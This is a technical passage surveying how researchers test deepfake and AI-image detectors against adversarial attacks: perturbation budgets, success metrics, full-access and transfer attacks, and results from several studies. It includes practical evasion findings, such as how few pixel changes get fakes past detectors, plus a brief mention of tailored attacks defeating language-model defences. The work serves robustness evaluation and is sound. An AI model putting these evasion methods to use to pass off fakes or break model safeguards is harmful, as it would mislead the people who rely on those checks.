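AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, is a set of four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically and use different objectives. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the detector's classification. Square Attack uses no gradients and instead tries random square-shaped changes, keeping those that help the attack. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds.

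AutoAttack's combination of attacks finds weaknesses that one good attack misses. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists the accuracy of seventeen publicly available hardened classifiers of everyday photographs at a budget of 4/255. Eleven of them were 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD with 100 steps.

AutoAttack is a good starting point, but it isn't an adaptive test, because its attacks are the same for every system. It doesn't account for a face finder, a rule for combining video frames or a defence devised after 2020. It also needs changes to run on an ordinary detector, because one of its two PGD attacks uses an objective that divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest class scores, and a detector has only two classes. Mamede and colleagues dropped that attack and rewrote the detector's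 output so that the other three would target the right threshold.

The problem also occurs outside image research. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested twelve defences for language models. The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

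Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". AI agents have since weakened that conclusion. By 2026, agents were designing new attacks on language models (*Claudini*, 2026) and choosing and tuning attacks on deepfake detectors (*ARMOR++*, Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

### Checking the attack itself

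When an attack fails, either the detector is robust or the attack is faulty. Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. list several signs of a faulty attack.

With an unlimited budget, an attack should always succeed, since the attacker can replace the fake with any photograph that the detector classifies as real. If the success rate levels off at 90% as the budget grows, something is wrong with the attack. Even an ℓ∞ budget of half the brightness range lets the attacker turn every image into the same grey square, so no detector can do better than guessing at that budget.

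A larger budget should never help the detector, because it permits every change that a smaller one does. For the same reason, an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one with limited access. A many-step attack should also do at least as well as a one-step attack.

The attack by Eddoubi and colleagues on one of their seven detectors broke two of these rules. With full access, it lowered the AUC to 0.05 at a budget of 16/255 but only to 0.07 at 32/255, where an attack prepared on the six other detectors reached 0.01. The full-access attack therefore missed stronger changes, possibly because it ran for only ten steps. This hardly matters for a detector that has already failed so badly, but if the AUC had stayed at 0.70, the same fault could have made a fragile detector look robust.

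Random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation serves as a control. If noise fools the detector on images where the attack fails, the attack needs work. If noise does as much damage as the attack, the detector is fragile to any disturbance, and the test reveals little about its resistance to attackers in particular. Noise alone isn't an adequate test because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion.

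Testers can also run the attack on a similar system without the defence, where it should succeed easily. Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, because some of the strongest known defences fail at least one item and a useless defence could pass them all.

### Counting the worst case for each image

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on four fakes:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Better of the two |
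|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | passes as real | caught | passes as real |
| 2 | passes as real | caught | passes as real |
| 3 | caught | passes as real | passes as real |
| 4 | caught | passes as real | passes as real |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A report that lists the attacks separately gives the impression that the detector withstands half of all attempts. But an attacker who can use either attack gets every image through. Let s(i, a) be 1 if attack a fools the detector on image i, and 0 otherwise. The per-image worst case is

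(1/n) · Σ maxₐ s(i, a)

which takes the best attack for each image before averaging. Averaging first and then picking the best attack gives maxₐ (1/n) · Σ s(i, a), which is 50% in the table. The per-image figure corresponds to the definition of robust accuracy.

Carlini and colleagues note that the two figures are often close in practice. This may be true when the attacker has full access and one attack is clearly the strongest, but the gap can be very large with substitute detectors, as described in the section on limited access.

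The per-image figure also assumes that the attacker knows which version of each image will pass, which usually requires trying several and seeing the detector's verdicts. Mamede and colleagues therefore describe their per-image results as upper bounds, not as the performance to expect from an attacker without feedback.

### Three meanings of attack success

Researchers calculate the attack success rate in different ways, and the figures aren't interchangeable. Mamede and colleagues count only the fakes that the detector caught before the attack, and report the share that then pass as real. Serrano and colleagues report the share of all attacked files that the detector misjudges, including files it would have misjudged anyway. For RAID, Eddoubi and colleagues used the relative fall in AUC:

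100 · (AUC before − AUC after) / AUC before

The ten files from the first section show how much these measures can differ. The photographs score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, and the fakes score 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches four of the five fakes, and the AUC is 0.88.

A weak attack lowers the fakes' scores to 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.65. A strong attack lowers the four caught fakes to 0.45 each and leaves the missed fake at 0.30. The last row of the table adds an attack on the photographs, which raises the scores of the four that the detector had accepted to 0.55.

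| Attack | Caught fakes that flip | Attacked files misjudged | Relative fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Weak, on fakes | 75% | 80% | 18% |
| Strong, on fakes | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| Strong, on fakes and photographs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under the definition by Serrano and colleagues, an attack that changes nothing has a success rate of 20% if the detector had already missed one of five fakes. Their unhardened detectors had an AUC of only 0.80 on Celeb-DF before any attack, so part of the success they report there comes from errors the detectors would have made anyway. Mamede and colleagues cite this study for their own definition, although the two formulas differ.

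The definition by Mamede and colleagues avoids that problem but doesn't show how good the detector was before the attack. If an attack makes a detector miss half of the fakes it used to catch, the success rate is 50% whether the detector originally caught 90% of fakes or 10%. A reader also needs the original detection rate. In the example, the detector caught 80% of the fakes and lost 75% of those to the weak attack, so it still catches 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of all the fakes.

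The relative fall in AUC can even rank attacks in the wrong order. The strong attack gets every fake past the detector but lowers the AUC only to 0.76, compared with 0.72 under the weak attack. The fakes score just below the threshold but still above most of the photographs. A defender who noticed could lower the threshold to 0.4 and catch four fakes again, with one false alarm. The attacker could then aim below the new threshold.

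In the last row, every photograph scores higher than every fake, so the ranking is reversed and the AUC is 0. Attacking both photographs and fakes makes this easy, because each score only has to move slightly past the threshold. If the attack changed only the fakes, it would have to push all of them below 0.05, the lowest score of any photograph.

An attacker who only wants fakes to pass gains nothing from the change between the last two rows, since all five fakes pass in both. Such an attacker also usually has no control over other people's photographs. The AUC values of 0.00 in the RAID tests therefore combine the effects of two attacks, disguising fakes and discrediting real images. For an attacker who only disguises fakes, the more useful figure is the share of attacked fakes that the detector still catches at a threshold set on unaltered photographs.

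## Experiments with full access to the detector: how small a change is enough

An attacker with full access can calculate which changes lower a detector's score, so full-access tests measure how little of a file has to change before the detector fails. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, ran early tests of this kind on one of the best detectors of the time. The detector was a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, trained on 720,000 images, half real and half from a single generator. It had an AUC of about 0.95 on images from most other generators, and JPEG compression and blurring barely lowered its accuracy.

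### The 2020 attacks

One attack looked for the smallest change that would get each fake past the detector. If δ is the change and f the fake score, the attack minimizes

‖δ‖₂ + c · f(x + δ)

where c sets how much a lower score counts against a larger change. The researchers searched for the smallest c that still took the score below the threshold, which they had set at a 5% false-alarm rate. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changes with an ℓ2 norm of 0.02 lowered the detection rate to 50%, and changes of 0.1 lowered it to 0.1%. Altering 26 of an image's 150,528 colour values by one step each gives a norm of 0.02. A network of the same design that sorts everyday photographs needed changes more than 16 times larger before it did no better than guessing. (Elsewhere in the paper, Carlini and Farid put the ratio at roughly 10.)

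Changes this small were useless in practice because saving the image erased them. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255. A change with a norm of 0.02, spread evenly over the image, shifts each value by about 0.013 on that scale, so rounding restores the original value.

Carlini and Farid therefore limited the next attack to changes of one whole step, which is the value of the lowest of the 8 bits, and searched for the fewest pixels that had to change. Half of the fakes passed as real with 1% of their pixels changed, 71.3% with 2%, 89.7% with 4%, and nearly all with 11%. These images still fooled the detector after being saved as PNGs or even JPEGs. Making photographs pass as fake was harder, and the attack had to change almost 7% of the pixels to succeed on half of them.

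Other attacks altered a fixed share of the pixels, or used one calculation for every fake:

| Change to the fakes | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| One step in 40% of the pixels | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| One step in every pixel | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| One visible patch of noise, the same for all fakes | 0.97 | 0.085 |
| One setting inside the generator, the same for all fakes | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it can still be 0.27 when nearly all fakes pass. These attacks changed only the fakes, so an AUC of 0.0005 means that almost every fake scored lower than almost every photograph.

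The patch measured 24 × 24 pixels, about 1% of the image. The researchers calculated it on 5,000 images and tested it on 10,000 others. The generator attack used StyleGAN, which takes one input for large features, such as pose and hair length, and another for fine details, such as freckles. The researchers found a single setting of the detail input that made the detector classify most of the images it produced as real. The resulting images looked as realistic as StyleGAN's usual ones.

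They also attacked a detector that identifies which generator an image came from, and counted an attack as successful only if the detector classified the image as real. For images from one generator, changing half of the pixels by one step lowered the detection rate from 99% to 0%.

To find out why the main detector was so sensitive, Carlini and Farid averaged the changes that had fooled it on 2,000 fakes. The average showed a regular pattern aligned with JPEG's 8 × 8 pixel blocks. They suspected that the real and fake training images differed in some trace of JPEG compression, and that the detector had learned to look for it, but they had not confirmed this. If they were right, part of the sensitivity came from a flaw in one training set.

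### Newer detectors

RAID, the benchmark by Eddoubi and colleagues, draws on the D³ dataset, which removes the most obvious compression difference by giving each generated image the same file format and compression strength as its paired real image. The researchers took 4,800 real images and generated four fakes for each, one with each of four text-to-image models, for a total of 24,000 images. They then altered every image, real and fake, with changes calculated to raise the average error of seven detectors. They used three attack methods, each at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, producing 216,000 attacked images.

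Four of the seven detectors were retrained on D³ before the attack, including the ResNet-50 design that Carlini and Farid had attacked. The published version of that detector had an AUC of 0.46 on the new images, and retraining raised it to 0.99.

The released collection is for testing detectors that the attack never used. For the full-access test, Eddoubi and colleagues attacked each of the seven detectors separately, on 5,000 images:

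| Detector | AUC, unaltered | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 design from 2020, retrained | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Variant that keeps more fine detail, retrained | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| UnivFD, retrained | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ConvNeXt network trained with reconstructed images | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Classifier using several layers of CLIP | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
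| Network that judges 9 × 9 pixel patches, retrained | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CLIP network trained with reconstructed images | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The retrained ResNet-50 failed completely even though its training images had matched compression, so an obvious JPEG difference can't fully explain its fragility. But the smallest budget here is eight times the single step that was enough in 2020, so the test doesn't show whether the retrained detector is as sensitive as the original.

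Detectors fail just as badly when the attacker alters only the fakes. Mamede and colleagues tested 60 detectors this way at 8/255. On average, their version of AutoAttack made 99.78% of the fakes that a detector had caught pass as real, and their other attack did so for 99.96%. The lowest figure for any detector was 89.66%.

Detectors that measure reconstruction error do no better. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, tested three of them on images from four generators, with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images per generator. At 8/255, the accuracy of all three fell to nearly 0% on every set. One of them, DIRE, uses a diffusion model to turn an image into noise and back, which takes many rounds of computation. Storing every round would need too much memory, so the researchers recomputed the rounds as they worked backward to calculate the gradient.

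MoDA, a video detector described in *Stop My Dancing! Understanding, Detecting and Attributing Motion-Aware Deepfake Videos* (2026), is a partial exception. It kept 57.12% accuracy when its designers attacked it with full access. Guessing gives 50% on a balanced test set, and a stronger attack could lower MoDA's accuracy further.

Random noise does far less damage than the full-access attacks. In the RAID noise test described in the first section, noise lowered the AUC by at most 16% of its clean value on average, while the attacks lowered it by at least 91.6% for every detector and budget.

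Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap on images from the generator FLUX. With noise at 8/255, DIRE was still about 85% accurate, and another detector, LaRE², about 75%. But in their worst cases, noise alone lowered a detector's accuracy to chance, so part of its failure under attack came from fragility to any disturbance.

### Why so little is enough

A change that is tiny compared with the image can be large compared with the evidence the detector uses. Jiang and colleagues measured this for reconstruction error. Let φ(x) be the error pattern that a detector extracts from image x, and x′ the attacked image. The relative change is

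ρ = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ / ‖φ(x)‖₂

For DIRE, ρ averaged about 0.9, so an attack that moved each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 altered the error pattern by about 90% of its original size. LaRE² had a lower ρ, but its accuracy still fell to almost zero, so the lower value did not protect it against an attacker with full access.

The same measurements help explain why getting a fake classified as real can be easier than getting a real photograph classified as fake. AEROBLADE, the third detector in the study, classifies an image as fake if its reconstruction error is low. An attacker can raise a fake's error without any fixed limit but can't lower a photograph's error below zero. Carlini and Farid had found the same imbalance in their ResNet-50 detector, but that detector doesn't measure reconstruction error, so the cause there must be different.

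### How the result changes with the budget

Each fake has a smallest change that gets it past the detector. At a budget of ε, the fakes that pass are those whose smallest change is no larger than ε. At a budget of zero, these are only the fakes that the detector already misses. Their share rises with the budget until it reaches 100%.

The linear detector from the theory section shows where the rise comes from. Its total for an image has to fall below zero for the image to pass, and an aligned change of size ε lowers the total by ε·m·n. A fake with total s therefore passes once

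ε > s / (m·n)

With m = 0.001 and n = 150,528, fakes with totals of 1, 3 and 6 need changes of about 1.7/255, 5.1/255 and 10.2/255 to pass. One of the three would pass in a test at 2/255, two at 8/255, and all three at 16/255.

In the full-access results on RAID, the performance of nearly all the detectors has already levelled off at a budget of 8/255. Larger budgets add no information about them, and the test doesn't distinguish a detector that fails at 1/255 from one that fails at 7/255. The AUC of the detector that uses several CLIP layers rises slightly because of the weakness in the attack described in the previous section.

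Smaller budgets are more informative. Demchenko and colleagues tested three reconstruction-based detectors at budgets from 1/255 to 10/255, using 300 fakes and 100 real images. The detectors generally reached an AUC of 0.5 or less by 3/255 or 4/255. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, AEROBLADE kept an accuracy of about 20% at 1/255, while DIRE failed almost as soon as the attack started. LaRE² resisted small budgets for a while on two of the four image sets, but its accuracy also fell to nearly zero as the attack ran longer, so a short attack would have overstated its robustness.

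Both studies tested AEROBLADE, but their results aren't directly comparable. Demchenko and colleagues measured how well it ranked altered fakes against untouched photographs, while Jiang and colleagues altered both the fakes and the photographs and measured accuracy at a threshold.

The curve can also flatten early if an attack doesn't target the detector's actual score. One of the two attacks by Demchenko and colleagues moves the autoencoder's compressed code of an image as far as possible from the original code. In one configuration, this attack lowered the AUC of the detector HFI to about 0.4 at 4/255, but the AUC rose slightly at larger budgets. Their other attack raises the reconstruction error directly, and it kept lowering the AUC as the budget grew.

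A large perturbation can even make a fake easier to detect. RDD, the third detector in the study, has an optional component that performed close to chance on unaltered images from the generator Midjourney. It became more accurate as the perturbations grew, because they made the fakes look less like the output of a generator. The component reduced the damage from the attack on the compressed code much more than the damage from the other attack. Neither attack took the component into account, so the result doesn't show that it would survive an adaptive attack.

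### What a viewer notices

A budget of 32/255 lets an attacker raise or lower every colour value by up to an eighth of the brightness range. Changes of this size may fool a detector and still make a person suspicious. Eddoubi and colleagues compared the attacked images in RAID with the originals using SSIM, the structural similarity measure from the first section, and LPIPS. LPIPS passes both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses, using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. It equals 0 for identical images.

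| Budget | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

RAID includes the larger budgets because a change has to be larger to work reliably on a detector that the attacker can't access. With full access, 8/255 was enough for all seven detectors. Changes at 32/255 are visible, so those results reveal little about fakes meant to be inconspicuous, and *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker et al., 2024) criticises RAID for allowing them.

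The budget is a poor guide to how visible a change is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that people hardly notice a slight rotation or shift of an image, although it can produce a very large norm. For example, if a picture consists of alternating black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every value by the full 255 steps, but the picture looks the same. A change with a small norm can also be obvious if it removes an important edge.

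The attacks by Carlini and Farid show the same problem. Their patch alters about 1% of the pixels, so it is a far smaller change than their one-step attack by the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed values. Yet anyone can see the patch, while the one-step attack can alter every pixel without a visible trace.

Visibility also depends on the picture, since noise that is lost in gravel can be obvious in a clear sky. *VIP* (2025), a study of attacks on models that describe images, found that changes under a fixed budget show most in flat, uniform areas. In the same study, attacks without a fixed budget produced images of higher measured quality than attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, or 51/255.

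Experiments with viewers confirm that norms are unreliable, but differ on what should replace them. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested which measures match the point at which people just notice a change. No pixel norm did, nor did SSIM or plain distances between a network's internal responses. The 3-norm, which cubes the changes instead of squaring them, came closest but still varied considerably. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), which collected viewers' ratings of attacked images, also rejects norms but recommends automatic image-quality measures instead. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found in its viewer study that LPIPS tracked how easily people noticed several kinds of attack.

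SSIM and LPIPS can give opposite impressions of the same attack. At 3/255, the two attacks by Demchenko and colleagues both had an SSIM of about 0.96, which suggests that the changes were almost invisible. But their LPIPS values were 0.24 and 0.38, close to those of RAID at 16/255 and 32/255, where SSIM was only 0.63 and 0.47. This comparison is rough because the two studies used images of different sizes. Reporting only SSIM would also make the two attacks by Demchenko and colleagues look equally hard to see, despite their different LPIPS values.

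### Attackers who ignore the limit

Real attackers do not have to stay within the 8/255 limit used in these tests. Someone spreading a fake can also crop it, recolour it or choose another picture. Carlini and Farid acknowledge this but argue that the limit makes the attacker's task harder. If a detector fails when the attacker may change each value by only one step, it also fails when the attacker has more options.

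They give an example of an attack that needs no calculation. Suppose a website's detector catches 90% of fakes. Someone who needs a profile picture but doesn't care which face it shows can upload different generated faces until one passes. If the results are independent, this takes ten attempts on average, and the chance that at least one of the first ten faces passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

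Changes outside the limit can also be hard to see. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) altered the colours or textures of ordinary photographs to fool image classifiers. People then saw each altered image beside its original for three seconds and were asked which was realistic. They chose the altered image 47.6% of the time after colour changes and 43.3% after texture changes, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart.

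A full-access test measures the worst case only for the kinds of change it allows. A detector that fails when each pixel can change by up to 8/255 is also unsafe against an attacker who has the same access and fewer limits on changing the image. But a detector that withstands every change up to 8/255 may still fail when someone recolours the image.

Another objection, from Serrano and colleagues, is that full-access attacks are largely unrealistic because deployed detectors rarely expose their internals. This is a fair point about commercial services, but researchers publish many detectors in full, and most of a detector that relies on a public autoencoder is already public.

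Even with access, a success rate near 100% doesn't show how often such attacks happen. Let d be the share of ordinary fakes that a detector catches, a the share of attacked fakes that it catches, and q the share of fakes that someone has attacked. The detector's overall detection rate is

(1 − q)·d + q·a

If a detector catches 95% of unaltered fakes and none of the altered ones, it still catches 94% of all fakes when attackers have altered 1% of them, but only 47.5% when they have altered half. Full-access tests measure the detection rate on altered fakes, but not the share of fakes that attackers alter.

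The value of q depends on who makes the fakes and how much effort they are willing to make. Carlini and Farid discuss a 17-year-old student who invented a candidate for the US Congress, built him a website and obtained a verified Twitter account for him. For the profile picture, the student used an unaltered face from a website that displays StyleGAN2 faces. The detector gave this picture a fake score of 87%, but rated it 99% real after an attack that left no visible difference. Carlini and Farid conclude that even a detector that a determined attacker can defeat would have made this hoax harder.

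## Experiments with limited access: substitute detectors and queries

An attacker who doesn't have access to a detector's internals can use a substitute detector to prepare a change to a file, hoping the change will also fool the target. An attacker who can submit files to the target can also use its outputs. In tests, the damage from both methods has ranged from almost none to nearly as much as an attack with full access causes.

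### Why a change carries over

The linear detector from the theory section shows how transfer can happen. Suppose that the substitute and the target are both linear and that all their weights have the same size m, but that some weights are positive in one detector and negative in the other. The attacker moves every colour value by ε in the direction that lowers the substitute's total. Where the two weights have the same sign, the move also lowers the target's total, and where the signs differ, it raises it. If the signs agree for a share q of the n values, the target's total falls by

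ε·m·n·(2q − 1)

At q = 1, the attack works as well as it would with full access. At q = 0.5, the value expected for two unrelated detectors, the effects cancel out.

Take a fake with a total of 3, which passes as real once the total falls below zero. With m = 0.001 and n = 150,528, as before, the signs have to agree for at least the following share of the values:

| Budget | Fall in the total with full access | Agreement needed |
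|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 4.7 | 82% |
| 16/255 | 9.4 | 66% |
| 32/255 | 18.9 | 58% |

A larger change can make up for a poorer substitute, which is why transfer tests often go beyond 8/255.

Real detectors aren't linear, but similar reasoning applies to their gradients. A change transfers if the direction that lowers the substitute's score also lowers the target's. Carlini and Farid explain that these directions agree because detectors trained to separate real from fake images learn similar boundaries between them, even if their designs and training images differ.

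### Early tests

In 2020, Carlini and Farid tested whether attacks transfer from a substitute they trained themselves to a target, the ResNet-50 detector from the previous section. The substitute was a ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family, trained on photographs and on fakes from the generator that produced the target's training fakes. Its training procedure was simpler than the target's, and its AUC was only 0.85, compared with 0.96.

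They then altered fakes by at most one step per colour value. The altered images lowered the substitute's AUC to 0.003 and the target's to 0.22. With full access, one-step changes to every pixel had lowered the target's AUC to 0.0005. The transferred attack was weaker, but the target still usually rated real images as more likely to be fake than the altered fakes. The substitute was a mediocre detector, but it was similar to the target. An attacker who didn't know which generator to train on might have done worse.

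Video detectors are harder to attack this way, because they also differ in how they find and crop the face. In *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (2021), Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues tested four detectors from the top three entries in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest. All four crop the face from each frame and classify it with a convolutional network. The researchers altered 100 real and 100 fake videos, with a limit of 16/255, to try to get each one misclassified. They counted only videos that the target had classified correctly before the attack.

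A plain attack always fooled the detector it was prepared on but often failed on the other three. The researchers then averaged the attack over random shifts, resizing and noise, as described earlier. The table gives the range of success rates on the three other detectors:

| Substitute | Plain attack | Averaged attack |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 (winning entry) | 38.5–59.5% | 62.0–89.0% |
| EfficientNet-B7 (NTech Lab) | 49.5–94.0% | 72.0–99.0% |
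| Xception (Team WM) | 12.0–13.0% | 33.5–49.0% |
| EfficientNet-B3 (Team WM) | 15.5–22.0% | 35.0–47.5% |

Over all twelve pairs, the average rose from 38% to 61%. Transfer was strongest between the two EfficientNet-B7 detectors, although they came from different teams and used different face finders. The averaged attack needed larger changes. The largest change in a frame was about 3.4 steps out of 255 on average, compared with 2 for the plain attack.

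Neekhara and colleagues also calculated a single noise pattern that could be added to every frame of any video, which an attacker could share with people who have no technical knowledge. A pattern prepared on NTech Lab's detector at 40/255 fooled each of the other three detectors on at least 75% of the videos, but it was easier to see.

This test can't show which similarity between detectors mattered most because, as Mamede and colleagues point out, the networks, face finders and training procedures all varied at once.

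### One substitute or several

For RAID, Eddoubi and colleagues attacked each of their seven image detectors with perturbations computed against each of the other six. They again measured success as the relative fall in AUC.

At 16/255, the outcome depended mainly on the type of network. Changes prepared on any of the three CLIP-based detectors lowered the AUC of the other two by at least 77.6%. The same changes lowered the AUC of two convolutional detectors, the retrained ResNet-50 and its variant, by at most 5.5%. When those two detectors served as substitutes for each other, the AUC reductions were 99.3% and 93.3%.

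Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. Changes prepared on the ResNet-50 variant lowered the AUC of the ConvNeXt detector by 90.8%, but changes prepared on the ConvNeXt detector lowered the variant's AUC by only 7.7%.

Eddoubi and colleagues then prepared changes on six detectors at once, by raising their average error, and tested them on the seventh. The table compares the result with that of the weakest and strongest single substitute for each target:

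| Target | Weakest single substitute | Strongest single substitute | Six substitutes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 design from 2020 | 3.6% | 99.3% | 73.5% |
| Variant that keeps more fine detail | 3.6% | 93.3% | 87.0% |
| UnivFD | 3.4% | 91.6% | 86.5% |
| ConvNeXt network | 5.9% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Classifier using several layers of CLIP | 18.5% | 95.4% | 94.3% |
| Network that judges 9 × 9 pixel patches | 27.8% | 59.4% | 54.7% |
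| CLIP network trained with reconstructed images | 0.6% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

For six of the seven targets, the strongest single substitute did more damage than all six together. But an attacker would have to know which substitute that was, and a wrong choice could have almost no effect on the target. Single substitutes average 35% over all 42 pairs, compared with 82% for the attack on all six together.

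The attack method also mattered at 8/255, where one designed for several substitutes lowered the left-out detector's AUC by 86% on average, compared with 71% for the standard attack. At 32/255, the two methods were almost equal.

Attacking one of the seven detectors with changes prepared on the other six is easier than attacking an unknown detector, because most of the targets had a close relative among those six. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore also tested changes prepared on all seven against nine other detectors. At 16/255, the AUC of these detectors fell by between 12.6% and 81.1%, with a median of 22%. Two fell sharply, one from 0.93 to 0.34 and the other from 0.78 to 0.15. Four of the nine had been trained on the same collection as four of the substitutes, but their AUC fell by only 12.6% to 27.7%, so shared training data alone was not enough for strong transfer.

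### What the substitute should share with the target

Serrano and colleagues compared attackers whose detector or images match the defender's with attackers whose don't. They trained five face detectors on FaceForensics++ and altered images with three attacks at a budget of 9/255. The attacks were PGD, a one-step version of it called FGSM, and FPBA, which also targets frequency patterns. The table shows the share of attacked files that the target misjudged:

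| Source of the attacked images | Detector used to prepare the changes | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | the target itself | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| FaceForensics++ | a different detector | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Celeb-DF | the target itself | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Celeb-DF | a different detector | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

In Serrano and colleagues' experiments, all the detectors, including the substitutes, were trained on FaceForensics++, and only the attacked images came from elsewhere. The Celeb-DF results therefore show how well the attacks work on unfamiliar footage, but not how well they work for an attacker who lacks the target's training data. This supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's, which is that attackers can do significant damage without access to the defender's kind of data.

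The Celeb-DF results are also odd. According to the paper's formulas, the attacker in the third row has full access to the target, but all three attacks succeeded less often there than in the fourth row, where the attacker used a different detector. This is one of the warning signs from the section on adaptive tests, and it suggests the full-access attacks on Celeb-DF were far from the strongest possible.

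Mamede and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the influences. They trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of:

- six networks, of which three are convolutional and three are transformers (networks that divide an image into patches and compare them)
- two kinds of pretraining, either on sorting everyday photographs or on recognising faces
- five sets of training fakes from DF40: face swaps, reenactments, fully synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four together

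They altered 2,000 fakes with two attacks at 8/255, using each of the 60 detectors in turn as the substitute. One attack was their version of AutoAttack. The other, called the averaging attack below, averages over small rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise, and continues until the substitute classifies the fake as real by a comfortable margin. They then tested the altered fakes on the other 59 detectors, which gave 3,540 pairs of substitute and target for each attack.

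Comparing all pairs directly could mislead, because two detectors with the same network may also have the same training. The researchers therefore compared pairs that were alike in every other respect. To measure the effect of the network, for example, they fixed the pretraining and training fakes of both detectors, and compared success rates when the networks were the same and when they were different. The table shows how many percentage points each shared feature added to the success rate:

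| Shared by substitute and target | AutoAttack | Averaging attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same network | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training fakes | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad type only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight effects are statistically significant. Knowing the target's network helps AutoAttack most, while knowing the target's pretraining and the fakes it was trained on helps the averaging attack most. The researchers trained each detector only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

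Sharing a broad network type helped attacks transfer only a little. Attacks transferred strongly among the CLIP-based detectors in RAID, but these detectors also share CLIP's pretraining, so the result fits the finding that shared pretraining matters.

Mamede and colleagues suggest that further training on deepfakes doesn't erase the sensitivities a network acquires in pretraining, although they didn't measure those sensitivities directly. If they are right, building a detector on a popular public network helps attackers, who can download the same network and build a substitute from it.

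### The average substitute and the best one

On average over all pairs, AutoAttack got 7.21% of the previously caught fakes past the target, and the averaging attack got 19.52%. These rates apply to an attacker who picks a substitute at random and submits each fake once.

Mamede and colleagues also calculated the worst case for each image, which they call an oracle. In a restricted test, they excluded every substitute that used the same network as the target or had been trained on all the types of fake used to train the target.

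| Choice of substitute | AutoAttack | Averaging attack | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average substitute | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Best for each image, restricted pool | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
| Best for each image, all 59 others | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |

The oracle figures are upper bounds because they assume the attacker knows which version of each image will pass. The restricted pool contains 30 or 40 substitutes, depending on the target, so two attacks produce 60 or 80 versions of each image to try. The full pool produces 118.

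Much of the difference between the average and oracle success rates comes from the number of attempts. If each of the 59 AutoAttack versions had an independent 7.21% chance of passing, at least one would pass 98.8% of the time. The measured rate, 91.90%, is lower because successes are not independent, and some fakes fail with almost every substitute.

An attacker who never sees a verdict can't choose this way, but can prepare a single version against several substitutes at once, as in the RAID tests. Mamede and colleagues didn't test this.

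### Why the published figures differ

The table collects the main transfer results:

| Study | Budget | What counts as success | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neekhara and colleagues | 16/255 | correctly classified videos that flip | one, averaged attack | 33.5–99.0% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 16/255 | relative fall in AUC | one | 0.6–99.3% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 16/255 | relative fall in AUC | six at once | 54.7–97.6% |
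| Serrano and colleagues | 9/255 | all attacked files that the target misjudges | one, PGD, same source of images | 89.8% |
| Mamede and colleagues | 8/255 | caught fakes that pass | average of 59 | 7.21% and 19.52% |
| Mamede and colleagues | 8/255 | caught fakes that pass | best for each image, restricted pool | 64.48% |

The gap between 89.8% and 7.21% is the most striking because the two budgets are almost the same. Differences in how success was measured explain little of it. Serrano and colleagues' measure includes files that the target would have misjudged anyway, but there should have been few of these, since their detectors had an AUC of 0.95 on FaceForensics++ before the attack.

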